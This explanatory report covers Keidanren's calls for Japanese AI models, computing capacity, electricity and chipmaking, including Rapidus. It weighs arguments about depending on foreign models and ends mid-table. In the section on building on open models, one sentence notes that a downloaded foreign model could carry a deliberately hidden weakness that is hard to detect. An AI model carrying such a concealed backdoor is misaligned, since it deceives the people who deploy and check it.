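# Keidanren's Calls for Japanese AI Models, Computing Power and Semiconductors

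## What Keidanren is and what it has asked for on AI

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is Japan's largest general business lobby. It dates from August 1946 and took its present form in 2002 by merging with Nikkeiren, an employers' federation that dealt with labour relations. It takes positions on almost all policy that affects companies, from pensions to trade treaties. Since June 2023 it has also argued that Japan must be able to develop AI itself and should not rely too heavily on models from abroad.

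The argument is mostly about foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a foundation model trained mainly on text. Training and running these models both take compute, or processing capacity, most of which is in data centres full of specialised chips, usually GPUs (graphics processing units). A country that wants its own foundation models needs chips and electricity as well as researchers, which is why Keidanren's requests on AI extend to industrial and energy policy. "Domestic AI" means AI developed in Japan, though people disagree about whether a Japanese company's adaptation of a foreign open model counts.

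Much of the money goes through the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which makes industrial policy, and NEDO, an agency under METI that funds industrial research and development. Together they run GENIAC, a programme that helps Japanese developers of generative AI pay for compute. METI also backs Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. In *科学技術立国戦略* (2026), a strategy for a nation built on science and technology, Keidanren called NEDO one of the core agencies for turning research into products. It asked such agencies to give people from the private sector a say in planning projects and choosing who receives the money, for which some of Keidanren's own members could apply.

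### Members and committees

Keidanren had 1,763 members on 1 April 2026: 1,580 companies, 150 associations and 33 special members, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). The associations include regional business federations and national bodies for single industries. A secretariat of 229 people does the daily work.

The chair is Yoshinobu Tsutsui, a special adviser to the insurer Nippon Life, who succeeded Masakazu Tokura in May 2025. As of 3 June 2026, the 20 vice chairs included the heads of NTT, Fujitsu, Sony and Mitsubishi Electric, a vice chair of Toyota, and the heads of the three largest banking groups and of two trading houses, Mitsubishi Corporation and Sumitomo Corporation. The president of NEC and the chair of Hitachi are vice chairs of a separate board of councillors. Some of these companies sell computing services and would gain from public support for domestic AI. Keidanren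 also has to speak for those that would mainly be customers and may prefer whichever model works best or costs least. SoftBank, which leads the Noetra consortium that the government chose in 2026 to build a Japanese foundation model, has nobody among the chairs and vice chairs.

Keidanren's policy committees prepare its positions. Its organisation chart lists eight under "innovation", covering fields such as the digital economy, start-ups, cybersecurity and defence, but none of them deals only with AI. Work on AI has moved between groups. The June 2023 paper carries the names of a taskforce on the use of AI and the committee on the digital economy. In May 2025 Keidanren set up a special committee on science and technology strategy, and seven months later it issued an emergency proposal on the subject. The annual report lists the March 2026 proposal on robots under industrial competitiveness.

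AI is also a small part of Keidanren's output. Keidanren lists about 45 main proposals, reports and statements for fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026), and only the robot proposal has AI in its title.

### Routes to government

Keidanren's most regular route to the government is its chair's seat on government councils. Hiroshi Okuda, the first chair after the 2002 merger, joined the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, where the prime minister and senior ministers discuss the budget with outside members. All but one of the later chairs, up to Tokura, also sat on major government councils. Tsutsui now sits on the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy and on the Japan Growth Strategy Council, which first met in November 2025 under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. METI minutes show that the members of the ministry's Industrial Structure Council elected Tsutsui as its chair, again succeeding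 Tokura.

These seats let a Keidanren chair put papers in front of ministers. In April 2026, *ＡＩの社会実装を前提とした人材力の強化に向けて* (Tsutsui, Nagahama and colleagues, 2026) urged the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy to rebuild education on the assumption that AI will be everywhere. Two of the four signatories, Tsutsui and Tomoko Namba of the internet company DeNA, are Keidanren officers. Cabinet Office minutes of a joint meeting of the two councils in July 2026 also list participants from outside business, including the head of the trade union confederation and Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo.

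Keidanren also takes its proposals directly to the prime minister. It presented the December 2025 emergency proposal to Takaichi at the Growth Strategy Council and explained the May 2026 strategy to her the month it was released. In July 2026 it planned to send her the document from its summer seminar, according to Jiji Press' *Keidanren Vows to Lead Efforts to Bolster Domestic Supply Chains*.

It is harder to say how much Keidanren's requests change policy. Keidanren writes in its annual report that the government's science and technology plan for 2026–2030 reflects much of what it proposed in April 2025, but that is the lobby's own account. In November 2025, the chair's submission to the government, Tsutsui's *重要政策課題* (2025) ("Important policy issues"), asked it to move away from single-year budgets and invest under longer plans that companies could rely on. The following June, Takaichi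 blamed Japan's weak investment partly on unpredictable supplementary budgets that cover one year at a time, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *経済財政諮問会議・日本成長戦略会議合同会議* (2026). Her position matches Keidanren's, but there is no record of whether either persuaded the other.

### The documents that bear on domestic AI

Ten Keidanren documents matter here. Several are broad economic programmes in which AI is one item among many.

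- 19 February 2019, *AI Utilization Strategy*: Keidanren wanted companies and society to become "AI-ready", and set out five principles for using AI.
- 9 June 2023, Keidanren's *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (2023): this was its response to ChatGPT, and it added the building of Japan's own ability to develop AI to the older aims of wider use and control of risks.
- October 2023: in a further proposal Keidanren made its case against depending on foreign AI models.
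- 16 April 2024, Keidanren's *日本産業の再飛躍へ* (2024) ("Toward a new leap for Japanese industry"): the aim was a long-term industrial strategy shared by government and business, with AI, robots, computing infrastructure and cheap electricity as part of its base.
- December 2024, *FUTURE DESIGN 2040*: Tokura's long-range vision described the economy and society that Keidanren wants by 2040, and most of the later documents build on it.
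- 15 April 2025, *Re:Genesis*: Keidanren wrote this to influence the government's science and technology plan for 2026–2030.
- 16 December 2025, emergency proposal on science and technology: its purpose was to press the new Takaichi government to act on the science part of *FUTURE DESIGN 2040*.
- 17 March 2026, proposal on a Robot (AI+) strategy: Keidanren, which uses "Robot (AI+)" for robots equipped with AI, wanted a national strategy for a field in which it thinks Japan can win.
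- 11 May 2026, *科学技術立国戦略*: this turned the science part of the 2024 vision into a programme running to 2040, including a proposal to consider a new science and technology ministry.
- 24 July 2026, Keidanren's *投資牽引型経済の実現* (2026) ("Achieving an investment-driven economy"): the summary of the summer seminar divided tasks between business and government, and asked the government for more effort on "sovereign AI", roughly AI that no foreign state or company can take away.

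Keidanren's 2019 strategy was about using AI. Keidanren made Japan's ability to build AI a separate aim only in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and from 2024 it mostly covered the subject in broader plans for industry and science.

Keidanren may publish an eleventh document. In the slides *「投資牽引型経済」の確立*, dated 18 June 2026, Tsutsui (2026) announced that Keidanren would study and then propose reforms of institutions and policy to meet the structural changes that AI brings to the economy and society. The slides gave no date for the proposal. No published version had been found by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the proposal has come out.

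### The "investment-driven economy" and its targets

Most of the 2026 documents share the slogan "investment-driven economy", which is based on a particular reading of Japan's last three decades. After the asset bubble burst in the early 1990s, companies cut what the Japanese call the three excesses of debt, equipment and staff. They turned cautious, became net savers and looked abroad for growth, while low wages held back spending at home. Keidanren now wants companies to reverse this by investing in equipment, research and people in Japan, including by raising wages. It hopes the resulting innovation will raise the economy's potential growth rate, the pace it can sustain over time, from about 0.7% a year to above 1%.

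Two numerical targets go with the slogan. One is for research and development, where Keidanren wants combined public and private spending to reach 50 trillion yen a year in fiscal 2040, up from 22 trillion in fiscal 2023, as Jiji Press reported. Spending would have to grow by nearly 5% a year for 17 years. Keidanren also expresses the target as 5% of gross domestic product (GDP), compared with 3.42% in Japan in 2023, 3.45% in the United States, 4.96% in South Korea and 6.35% in Israel. The two versions of the target match only if the economy grows as Keidanren hopes. Keidanren estimated in *FUTURE DESIGN 2040* that, with reforms, nominal GDP would reach 1,006 trillion yen in fiscal 2040, and Tokura (2025) presented that figure to the government the next month in *国内投資の拡大に向けて*.

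Companies account for almost 80% of Japan's research spending, so most of the extra money would have to come from them. Jun Sawada, the NTT chair and a Keidanren vice chair, called the May strategy "our declaration that private companies actively take action". Keidanren can urge its members to spend but cannot require them to.

The other target is for private capital investment in Japan, meaning what companies spend on things like buildings and equipment, and Keidanren raised it in the summer of 2026. Tokura had announced the original figures of 135 trillion yen in fiscal 2030 and 200 trillion in fiscal 2040 at the Prime Minister's Office in January 2025, The Japan Times reported. On 3 June 2026 Takaichi told Keidanren's annual meeting by video that she hoped for more than 200 trillion. Jiji Press' *Keidanren Chief Calls for Boosting Japan's Growth Potential* (2026) reports that Tsutsui replied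 that the existing target was "ambitious" but "not infeasible", and that the private sector needed the ambition to go beyond it. His slides of 18 June still had 200 trillion. The Cabinet Office minutes record that he then told the council, apparently on 30 June, that Keidanren would aim for 250 trillion, and the July seminar document has the new figure.

Keidanren gave no reason in its July document for raising its target. Prime Minister Takaichi gave none either when she thanked Tsutsui for the "ambitious" figure in a speech at the federation's 80th anniversary party in October (Prime Minister's Office, *日本経済団体連合会創立８０周年記念パーティ*, 2026). Keidanren may have raised the target because she had asked. That is the most obvious explanation and it fits the timing, but it is still a guess. The government had also settled its own investment plans in late June, which might have made a higher number look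 more plausible.

The increase is large. Private investment was about 125 trillion yen in fiscal 2025. Reaching 200 trillion by fiscal 2040 would take growth of about 3.2% a year, close to the whole economy's nominal growth of about 3% in Keidanren's reform scenario. Reaching 250 trillion would take about 4.7% a year, and investment would be about a quarter of GDP in that scenario instead of a fifth.

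Both sets of figures are nominal, so rising prices count towards them, and Japan could get a good part of the way to 250 trillion yen by paying more for the same machines. Soon after Tokura's announcement, the NLI Research Institute (2025) noted that investment had climbed well above its old trend in nominal terms but had grown little once adjusted for inflation.

Both targets cover the whole economy, and Keidanren has not set aside a share of either for AI. A new car plant counts towards the investment figure, for example, and a drug company's laboratory work counts towards the research figure. For comparison, Takaichi said in June 2026 that public and private investment in 62 products and technologies should pass 370 trillion yen in total by 2040. For physical AI, which perceives the physical world and acts in it, for example by controlling robots, the figure was 10.5 trillion yen up to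 fiscal 2040, or 78.5 trillion with the semiconductors at the core of such systems. The government's figures are totals over many years, while Keidanren's 250 trillion yen is for a single year.

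## The case against depending on foreign AI models

Keidanren makes the argument most fully in *AI Utilization Strategy II*, published on 17 October 2023, four months after the response to ChatGPT. In Part IV, it calls it essential for Japan to be able to develop AI "without overly relying on the models of other countries". The word "overly" is important because discussions of domestic AI often treat relying less on foreign models as if it meant not needing them.

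### Four different aims

People who want domestic AI may want any of four things:

- being able to develop AI, which means having the researchers, data and machines to train a capable model
- owning a Japanese model, to which a Japanese company or the state holds the rights
- controlling data and access, so that Japan decides where its data go and nobody abroad can switch a service off
- doing without foreign AI altogether.

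A country can have some forms of AI independence without others. A Japanese bank that downloads a Chinese open model and runs it on its own premises controls its data and access but owns no Japanese model. A Japanese company that offers its own model only through an American cloud service owns a model but does not fully control the data or access to it.

Keidanren plainly asks for the ability to develop AI. It assumes that Japanese models will follow, since it writes of "developing Japan's own AI models" and wants them to spread abroad. Keidanren asked for less on control in 2023. It wanted international rules to stop any country from forcing Japanese companies to hand over data, algorithms or models, and suggested using domestic clouds alongside foreign ones. It never asked Japan to do without foreign AI. In the same proposal, it urged companies to use AI in everything they do, at a time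 when most of the capable models were foreign.

AI sovereignty is closest to the aim of control. It means a country's ability to decide which AI it uses, and on what terms, without another state or company being able to stop it. The term has no agreed official definition, as Miho Tanabe notes in a 2025 report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリン AI*. Some people use "sovereign AI" to mean only a domestic model. Tanabe uses it for the whole system, including data, machines, operation and security, and says the goal is to limit the risks of dependence, not to reach self-sufficiency. Keidanren did not define the term when it asked the government for more work on "sovereign AI" in July 2026. The request shares a bullet point with one for an industrial base in dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

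### Competition

Keidanren begins its argument with competition. It fears relying too much on "a particular foundational AI model". A company that has built its products around one supplier's model may find it expensive to switch, and the supplier can then raise prices or change the terms.

The obvious objection is that customers can use several models, none of which has to be Japanese. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) recommended this to the Japanese government in July, in its comments on a draft of the national AI plan. It wants public bodies to buy from several vendors and to judge Japanese and foreign products by the same performance standards. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which would lose sales if the government favoured Japanese suppliers, but that interest does not make the point about several vendors wrong. Keidanren itself offers another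 remedy elsewhere in the 2023 proposal, which calls for rules to stop dominant AI companies from abusing their bargaining position. Regulators can apply such rules to companies of any nationality.

Keidanren could reply, correctly, that three American suppliers are still subject to one American government, but that is an argument about security rather than competition. Competition alone gives Japan a reason to want more suppliers, and a Japanese one would be welcome mainly as an additional supplier.

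### Language and culture

Keidanren also argued that most generative models had learned mainly from English data and so could not reach their full potential in a country like Japan, with a different language and culture. It wanted Japanese AI to be capable of "modes of expression particular to the Japanese language and culture".

The argument about fluency is weaker than it was in 2023, because foreign models now write much better Japanese. Foreign companies that want Japanese customers also have good reason to keep improving their models.

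The cultural argument is harder to dismiss. Tanabe notes that American models work in many languages but tend to carry Western values and assumptions, because so much of their training data is in English. Developers can also build in political limits. When a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in early 2025, users found it avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. Japanese users will notice bad grammar at once but may miss a slant, especially on subjects they know little about.

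A Japanese model would also have a slant, that of whichever company trained it. Being able to compare models would help more directly. *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), from the Liberal Democratic Party, which leads the government, proposes that Japan should be able to compare several models by what they maximise and which values they put first. Comparing them well takes people who understand how developers train models, so the proposal is a better argument for Keidanren's request for the ability to develop AI than for any one national model.

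### Supply and access

Keidanren's third premise, written in 2023, is about GPUs. Keidanren saw a "scramble among countries and companies" for them and wanted to prevent a skewed pattern of suppliers from holding back AI development in Japan. People often cite the premise as a warning that foreigners could cut Japan off from AI, but it deals with the parts needed to build models and does not discuss a foreign company withdrawing a finished model from Japanese users.

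Tanabe warns that if the state comes to depend on foreign AI, losing service or access to data during an emergency or an international dispute could threaten national security. A foreign government could also change the law that governs the supplier.

Japan has already had to negotiate over the most sensitive models, even though American companies earn money in Japan and have no commercial reason to leave, and Japan and the United States are close allies. In May 2026 Anthropic was letting only a limited number of companies and groups use Claude Mythos, because the model is so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive met Masaaki Taira, who heads the ruling party's cybersecurity work, and promised to cooperate with Japan's defences against cyberattacks. Two weeks later,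 OpenAI agreed to give certain Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber "in coordination with the U.S. government", as the finance minister put it in Mondo Visione's *Press Conference By KATAYAMA Satsuki, Japan Minister Of Finance* (2026). The minister welcomed this, and the institutions got a model they wanted, but an American company decided which of them would have it, and Washington had a part in the arrangement.

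A more recent case also illustrates the risk of depending on foreign models, though it is not part of Keidanren's own argument. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A Japanese manufacturer that had planned its next product around the next Claude model would now have to wait, and neither it nor the Japanese government had a say in the decision.

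Anthropic's pause is only limited evidence against depending on foreign models. It does not single out Japan, since it also applies to general customers in the United States. It covers new models and leaves existing ones in service, and other companies still sell strong models. A Japanese alternative would fill the gap only if it were as good as the models Anthropic is holding back, and its developer would then face the same question about misuse.

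A weaker domestic model could still help with a different danger, that of a ministry or power company losing an AI service it uses every day. An adequate replacement may be enough in that case. Concern about access to foreign models is therefore a good argument for fallbacks in essential services, but it does little to justify trying to match the most advanced American models.

### Income from Japanese content

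Keidanren's fourth premise concerns Japan's games, anime and manga. Pictures and video reach foreign audiences easily because they depend little on language, and Keidanren expected "overwhelming profits" if Japan handled the rights well. If it did not, other people's AI would use the material without control, and Japan would lose income and competitiveness. Keidanren therefore wanted rules that return money to whoever supplies the data. It also wanted Japan to develop image and video models with "earning potential".

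Whether artists get paid for training data depends on copyright law and contracts, not on who owns the model. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets Japanese and American developers alike analyse published works without permission, unless doing so would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025), the company's economic blueprint for the country, praises this flexibility and asks Japan to keep it. OpenAI would benefit because it needs training material. BSA, which also represents developers, complains that the government has not explained who would pay which content owners, or on what grounds. In 2023, Keidanren wanted appropriate profits for rights holders, but it also asked that any new right to opt out of training not burden the companies training models too heavily.

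A Japanese developer could keep its profits in Japan, which might justify some investment in image and video models if customers will pay for them. But this is an ordinary argument for industrial policy, and it would apply equally to a country with no worries about access to foreign AI.

### Limits that Keidanren accepted

In the same part of the proposal, Keidanren concedes that Japan "currently lags significantly far behind internationally" in foundation models for generative AI. It considers Japan stronger in fields such as image recognition, and recommends dividing limited resources between generative AI, basic research and related technology.

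Keidanren also asked for rules consistent with those of other countries, so that Japan's efforts would not end up "evolving in a different direction from the rest of the world". It gave nearly the same warning about the models themselves, and suggested developing some with data from countries where Japanese companies do business. A model that worked only in Japan would have a small market, which would make its successor hard to fund.

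One business group, the Japan Association of New Economy, draws a harsher conclusion from Japan's late start. Led by Hiroshi Mikitani of the internet group Rakuten, it told the government in November 2025 that full-scale competition in AI's foundational technologies "is not realistic". Its *Submission of Comments on the Draft Outline of the AI Outline* (2025) called for Japan to combine AI with manufacturing and robotics instead of protecting domestic industries. *JX宣言2026* (2026), the association's July declaration, rejects a spending race with the United States and China but still favours cheap, efficient Japanese models specialised in the Japanese language and in companies' own data. Start-ups and internet firms benefit from good AI at a low price, but gain little from subsidies to older electronics companies.

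JEITA, the trade association for electronics and IT companies, by contrast explicitly calls for the rapid development of domestic AI base technology and for "technological sovereignty" in *IT/エレクトロニクス産業の競争力強化と日本の勝ち筋* (2026). Some JEITA members could expect to build that technology. Keidanren's milder wording is unsurprising, since it represents buyers as well as sellers.

### What Keidanren says about the United States

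In October 2023 Keidanren wrote about "other countries" and "a particular" model without naming any US company, leaving readers to infer a reference to OpenAI.

Keidanren was more direct in its May 2026 strategy, where it calls it an undeniable fact that the United States and China lead the world overwhelmingly in AI, and writes that Japanese companies compete every day with global giants, including the big American technology firms. It concludes that Japan should hurry to use AI throughout industry, because the country is short of workers and resources. It also wants the authorities to consider global markets when they apply merger law, so that Japanese firms facing such large rivals can pool their money, technology and staff. Neither recommendation has much to do with replacing American models. Keidanren had worried in 2023 about AI companies becoming too dominant, and by 2026 it was also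 worried that Japanese companies were too small.

Keidanren has said very little on the subject since. Tsutsui's June 2026 slides present the rivalry between the United States and China as a problem for trade and the international order, but don't mention American AI providers. The July seminar document does not name any either. Keidanren wants Japan to divide roles with like-minded countries where it cannot manage alone, and those countries would normally include the United States. As of early December, no Keidanren statement on US AI providers since June had been found.

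Other Japanese business leaders want to work more closely with the Americans. In October 2026 the Japanese and US business councils, which are separate from Keidanren, met in Washington and called for the two countries to cooperate more on AI and align their rules, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's white paper, drafted by its subcommittee on AI and web3, rejects what it calls "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". AI depends on several layers, including chips, computing power, cloud services, data, models and applications, and a country that owns a model may still depend on others for everything underneath it. The party therefore proposes moving from "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty", which it describes as "neither complete domestic self-sufficiency nor full dependence on others".

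Under this approach, Japan would secure autonomy, substitutes and resistance to disruption in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research. For other uses, it would choose the best technology available, whoever made it. Japan would also try to make other countries depend on it for products such as semiconductor wafers and chipmaking equipment, reasoning that countries that need those products will listen to it.

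This is more useful than a general wish for domestic AI, because it helps officials decide where a Japanese model is worth having. It also suits a governing party, which can support a national model and buy American services under the same policy. It leaves the hard decisions open, such as how much quality a ministry should give up for more control.

BSA agrees that sovereignty is not self-sufficiency. It also argues that domestic ownership and location in Japan are neither necessary nor sufficient for sovereignty, and that the government should judge by control, security and accountability. It says technical safeguards and contracts can manage dependence on foreign suppliers. BSA is right that ownership is not sufficient, since a Japanese company may run its model on foreign chips or in a foreign cloud. The argument that ownership never matters is less convincing. A contract with an American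 company would let a Japanese ministry sue the company, but would not stop the US government from ordering it to suspend the service.

OpenAI writes that no country can develop and deploy AI alone, and recommends partnerships with foreign companies. But it also supports domestic chip production, and wants Japan to treat chips, data centres and energy together as a national project. Its recommendations do not include a Japanese foundation model. OpenAI sells models and needs chips, data centres and electricity to run them, so its advice on what Japan should build at home suits its business.

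### Building on open models

In May 2026 Hiroshi Mikitani told a government council on digital policy that domestic AI matters for economic security and control of data, and would keep Japan from becoming an "AI colony". But he argued that global companies are competing to offer ever better models, and that insisting on an all-Japanese system would leave Japan behind in using AI. As a compromise, he proposed in *AI の導入・活用の徹底的な強化に向けた意見* (2026) that Japanese AI be built on the best open models from around the world. He wanted public support for developers to keep covering this work, and he wanted the government to use the results. He also said ministries should combine several models and review their choice every year.

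Subsidy rules that accept adaptations of foreign models would suit a company like Rakuten, which has an AI business, but the proposal has real advantages. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough computing power can download them, run the model and train it further. Nobody can withdraw a copy already on a Japanese server, and users can keep their data on their own premises. Tanabe adds that open models have made it easier for other countries to develop capable AI, because publishing them spreads knowledge of methods as well as software.

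The best open models are Chinese, however, and Japan has at least as much reason to worry about depending on China as on the United States. Once Japan has a copy of an open model, it mostly no longer depends on the developer for that version. But it would still depend on a Chinese company to publish the next one, and the company or its government might decide against it. Japanese developers could then continue from the old version, but they would still need chips and would gradually fall behind.

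A downloaded model keeps what it learned in training. The answers about Tiananmen Square were easy to find because people knew to ask. Further training can change such answers, but developers adapting the model have to find them first, and a deliberately hidden weakness would be much harder to find. Mikitani attaches the condition that there be no problem with economic security or cybersecurity. That condition matters a great deal for Chinese models, and someone in Japan must have the skill to check whether they meet it. A developer could start from an open model made in a friendlier country, but might have to accept lower quality.

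So open models give Japan a good deal of control over what it runs today, but they don't give it a fully Japanese model. Japan also still needs expertise, because finding faults in a foreign model, retraining it and keeping it useful after its maker stops publishing takes many of the same skills as training a model from scratch.

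## Computing power and semiconductors

To train a model, a Japanese developer needs a chip design, a factory to make the chip, a data centre to house it, a company to run the data centre as a cloud service, and electricity. Each can come from a different country, so Japan can stop depending on other countries for one and still depend on them for the rest. Keidanren has made requests about all of them, mostly in October 2023 and April 2024. The government was working on several before Keidanren asked.

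### GPUs and advanced chips

In October 2023 Keidanren called on the government to "actively back urgent efforts to acquire GPUs". It also asked for stable supplies of the other key goods that AI development needs, and asked the government to consider moving production to Japan. It did not mention Rapidus, which was then about a year old.

In its April 2024 strategy, Keidanren noted that the United States, South Korea and Taiwan control the design and production of the most advanced GPUs and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside them. Demand for both was growing worldwide. In the short term, Keidanren wanted the Japanese government and companies to work with the Americans to secure GPUs quickly. In the longer term, it thought it "desirable" for Japan to design and make advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, and it asked the state to keep supporting the technology.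 This wording was milder than its wording on nuclear power, which it called indispensable in the same document.

Keidanren also called for support for Japanese companies that make chipmaking machines and materials. These companies are already strong, and foreign chip factories need their products, so supporting them is less risky than starting a new chipmaker.

The government's main answer is a plan to provide more than 10 trillion yen of public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. METI's *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (2025), a slide deck on generative AI, divides this into about 6 trillion yen of subsidies and commissioned work and at least 4 trillion yen of financial support, such as share purchases and loan guarantees. A new law lets the state give such financial support to the mass production of next-generation chips, which is Rapidus's business. METI's chip strategy had also brought Taiwan's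 TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, to Japan. Keidanren was therefore endorsing a policy that was well under way.

### Data centres and cloud services

Keidanren's requests cover both computing hardware and who operates it. A data centre in Japan is not necessarily under Japanese control, because an American company may run it. Keidanren wanted public funding for large-scale compute, including supercomputers. In 2023 it asked Japan to explore using domestic clouds, and in 2024 it asked the government to make active use of them in the Government Cloud, the shared system for ministries and local authorities.

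In April 2024 METI announced 72.5 billion yen (about $480 million) in funding for computing hardware at five Japanese companies, including the telecoms group KDDI, according to Chiang's *Japan's GenAI boost*. The wider programme draws on supplementary budgets for fiscal 2022 and 2023. Fiscal 2022 ended in March 2023, so the state had set aside some of the money before Keidanren published its October proposal.

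By the end of March 2025 the companies in the programme had installed about 9.8 exaflops of capacity, according to METI. One exaflops is a billion billion calculations a second. METI expected the total to reach 60 by March 2028, about six times as much. Its slides list recent progress at four companies:

- Highreso began offering Nvidia H200 chips in December 2024.
- GMO Internet decided in May 2025 to buy more H200s.
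- SoftBank finished installing more than 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in July 2025.
- Sakura Internet opened a Blackwell service the following month.

Japanese developers can rent this capacity, but it is small compared with what the largest American companies buy. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that SpaceX was seeking $40 billion for Nvidia chips, more than 80 times the April 2024 subsidy. METI's programme can support specialised models and moderately large general ones, but it will not let Japan match the American leaders in scale.

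METI gives several reasons for wanting the machines in Japan, including data security, quick responses and the "digital deficit", the gap between what Japan pays and earns abroad for digital services, which was 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. Renting from Sakura instead of Amazon keeps the rental fee in Japan, but Sakura has to buy the chips from Nvidia. Because that purchase counts as an import of goods, renting from Sakura reduces the digital deficit by more than it improves Japan's overall trade balance.

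Other public money went directly to American cloud providers. The first round of GENIAC, in 2024, covered developers' bills at Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Using these providers was probably the quickest way for a developer to get thousands of GPUs that spring. Later rounds let developers choose any provider.

### Electricity

Keidanren presses hardest on electricity. In April 2024 it cited an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity consumption would double by 2026, and noted that Japan can hardly buy power from its neighbours because it is an island country. It asked the government to publish demand forecasts for 2030, 2040 and 2050 and to align its energy plan with its plans for chips and digital industry. It also asked the government to speed up restarts of nuclear plants that the regulator has found safe, replace old reactors and build new ones, expand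 renewable power and strengthen the grids.

Keidanren also called for chips and networks that carry data with light instead of electricity, which could cut power use sharply. NTT, whose chair is a Keidanren vice chair, is one of the main companies developing this technology.

The government has moved toward Keidanren's position on nuclear power. Its February 2025 energy plan dropped an earlier aim to reduce reliance on nuclear power as far as possible, and projects that nuclear will supply about 20% of electricity in fiscal 2040. Keidanren wants more. Tsutsui's June 2026 slides show 15 reactors back in service, three more with the regulator's permission, and 18 under review or yet to apply. Even if every reactor runs for 60 years, only 23 will be left in 2050, when a 20% share would require about 40. Tsutsui wants the state to take the lead.

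The argument about dependence is strong here. Japan produces only 15.3% of the energy it uses, and it generates most of its electricity from fossil fuels, nearly all of which it imports. It imports uranium too, but a country can store years' worth of it.

However, new reactors will come too late for the data centres that companies want to build now. Getting a grid connection is often the obstacle for these projects. METI reports that some customers face a wait of more than ten years, partly because others hold places in the queue for stalled projects. The government plans to choose a few regions, build power lines there before customers apply, and steer data centres towards them. In November 2025 it was still inviting proposals from local authorities. The plan resembles Keidanren's 2024 request to plan industrial sites and energy supply together, though METI does not credit Keidanren with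 the idea in its slides.

### Rapidus: owners, money and Keidanren's support

Rapidus is a foundry, so it intends to make chips that other companies design. Its factory is in Chitose, Hokkaido, and it is developing its process with IBM. It plans to start with "2-nanometre" chips, which are faster and use less energy than earlier ones. The name refers to a generation of technology, not the size of any part. Rapidus also wants to package the finished chips, which includes joining several small ones into a larger product. *Rapidus links 2nm chips, HBM and advanced packaging in AI foundry strategy* (Li, 2026) describes packaging as central to the company's plan.

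凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026) lists Rapidus's founding shareholders as Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, the memory maker Kioxia and MUFG Bank. At least five of these companies or their parent groups have an executive in Keidanren's leadership. SoftBank does not, but it owns part of Rapidus, builds subsidised data centres and leads Noetra, so it has a stake in almost every layer of the policy.

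The public bears most of the financial risk in Rapidus. Okasaka and Nussey (2026), in *Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers*, put the state's backing at $15 billion. A November report, 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), says that more than 2 trillion yen, or about $13 billion, has been formally allocated. The allocated sum is roughly 16,000 yen per resident of Japan and more than 27 times the cloud subsidy of April 2024.

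Keidanren has supported Rapidus by name, but briefly. In April 2024 it cited Rapidus and TSMC's arrival as projects that secure chip supplies and create demand in the surrounding region and related industries. In an appendix, it said it had high hopes for both projects' contribution to economic security. It did not request a specific sum for Rapidus or set any conditions for it. Tsutsui's June 2026 slides mention neither Rapidus nor semiconductors, though they cover economic security and energy at length.

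### Progress by December 2026

Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025. According to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), by July 2026 the company had a prototype 2-nanometre transistor and was running the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. The prototype is only an early step, because a useful chip has billions of transistors and nearly all must work.

The trouble appears to be in SRAM, the small, fast memory built into a processor. An advanced logic chip needs hundreds of millions of SRAM cells. In November, people familiar with the project said that Rapidus could not yet make working cells and was at least months behind a schedule that required stable production by the summer. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also reports that the transistors work but the memory does not. Rapidus replied that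 it still aimed to begin mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that details of its research were confidential (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026).

Three weeks later Rapidus changed the plan. It had meant to launch standard chips, for uses such as cars and robots, together with high-performance chips for AI data centres. It now expects to start with the standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028, and to follow with the AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later. Rapidus says this is because customers keep asking for more. Each type needs its own process design kit, the rules and data customers use to design a chip for a particular factory, and the kit for AI chips needs major changes.

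That may be true, but it is probably only part of the explanation. The Japanese business daily Nikkei also reported slow progress on memory cells and problems with stable production, according to Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). This fits the November accounts, which would otherwise be weak evidence because they came from unnamed people. Chipmakers, including TSMC, normally start with the easier product. But TSMC has been making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in volume since the summer of 2026, so Rapidus's AI chips will be almost two years behind even if they arrive at the start of fiscal 2028.

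Rapidus is also short of customers. In July it had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume. In October it announced 17 partners that will help customers design chips, including the American design software company Synopsys and India's Infosys. An investor told Okasaka and Nussey that the news was "not yet evidence of commercial traction".

### A Japanese model on imported GPUs

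The table compares three ways a Japanese company could train a language model. It could use Nvidia GPUs in a Japanese-run data centre in Hokkaido, rent computing power from an American cloud company, or, in the future, use chips made by Rapidus.

| Layer | American cloud | Japanese data centre, Nvidia GPUs | Japanese data centre, chips from Rapidus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | United States | United States, or Japan if a Japanese company designs the chip |
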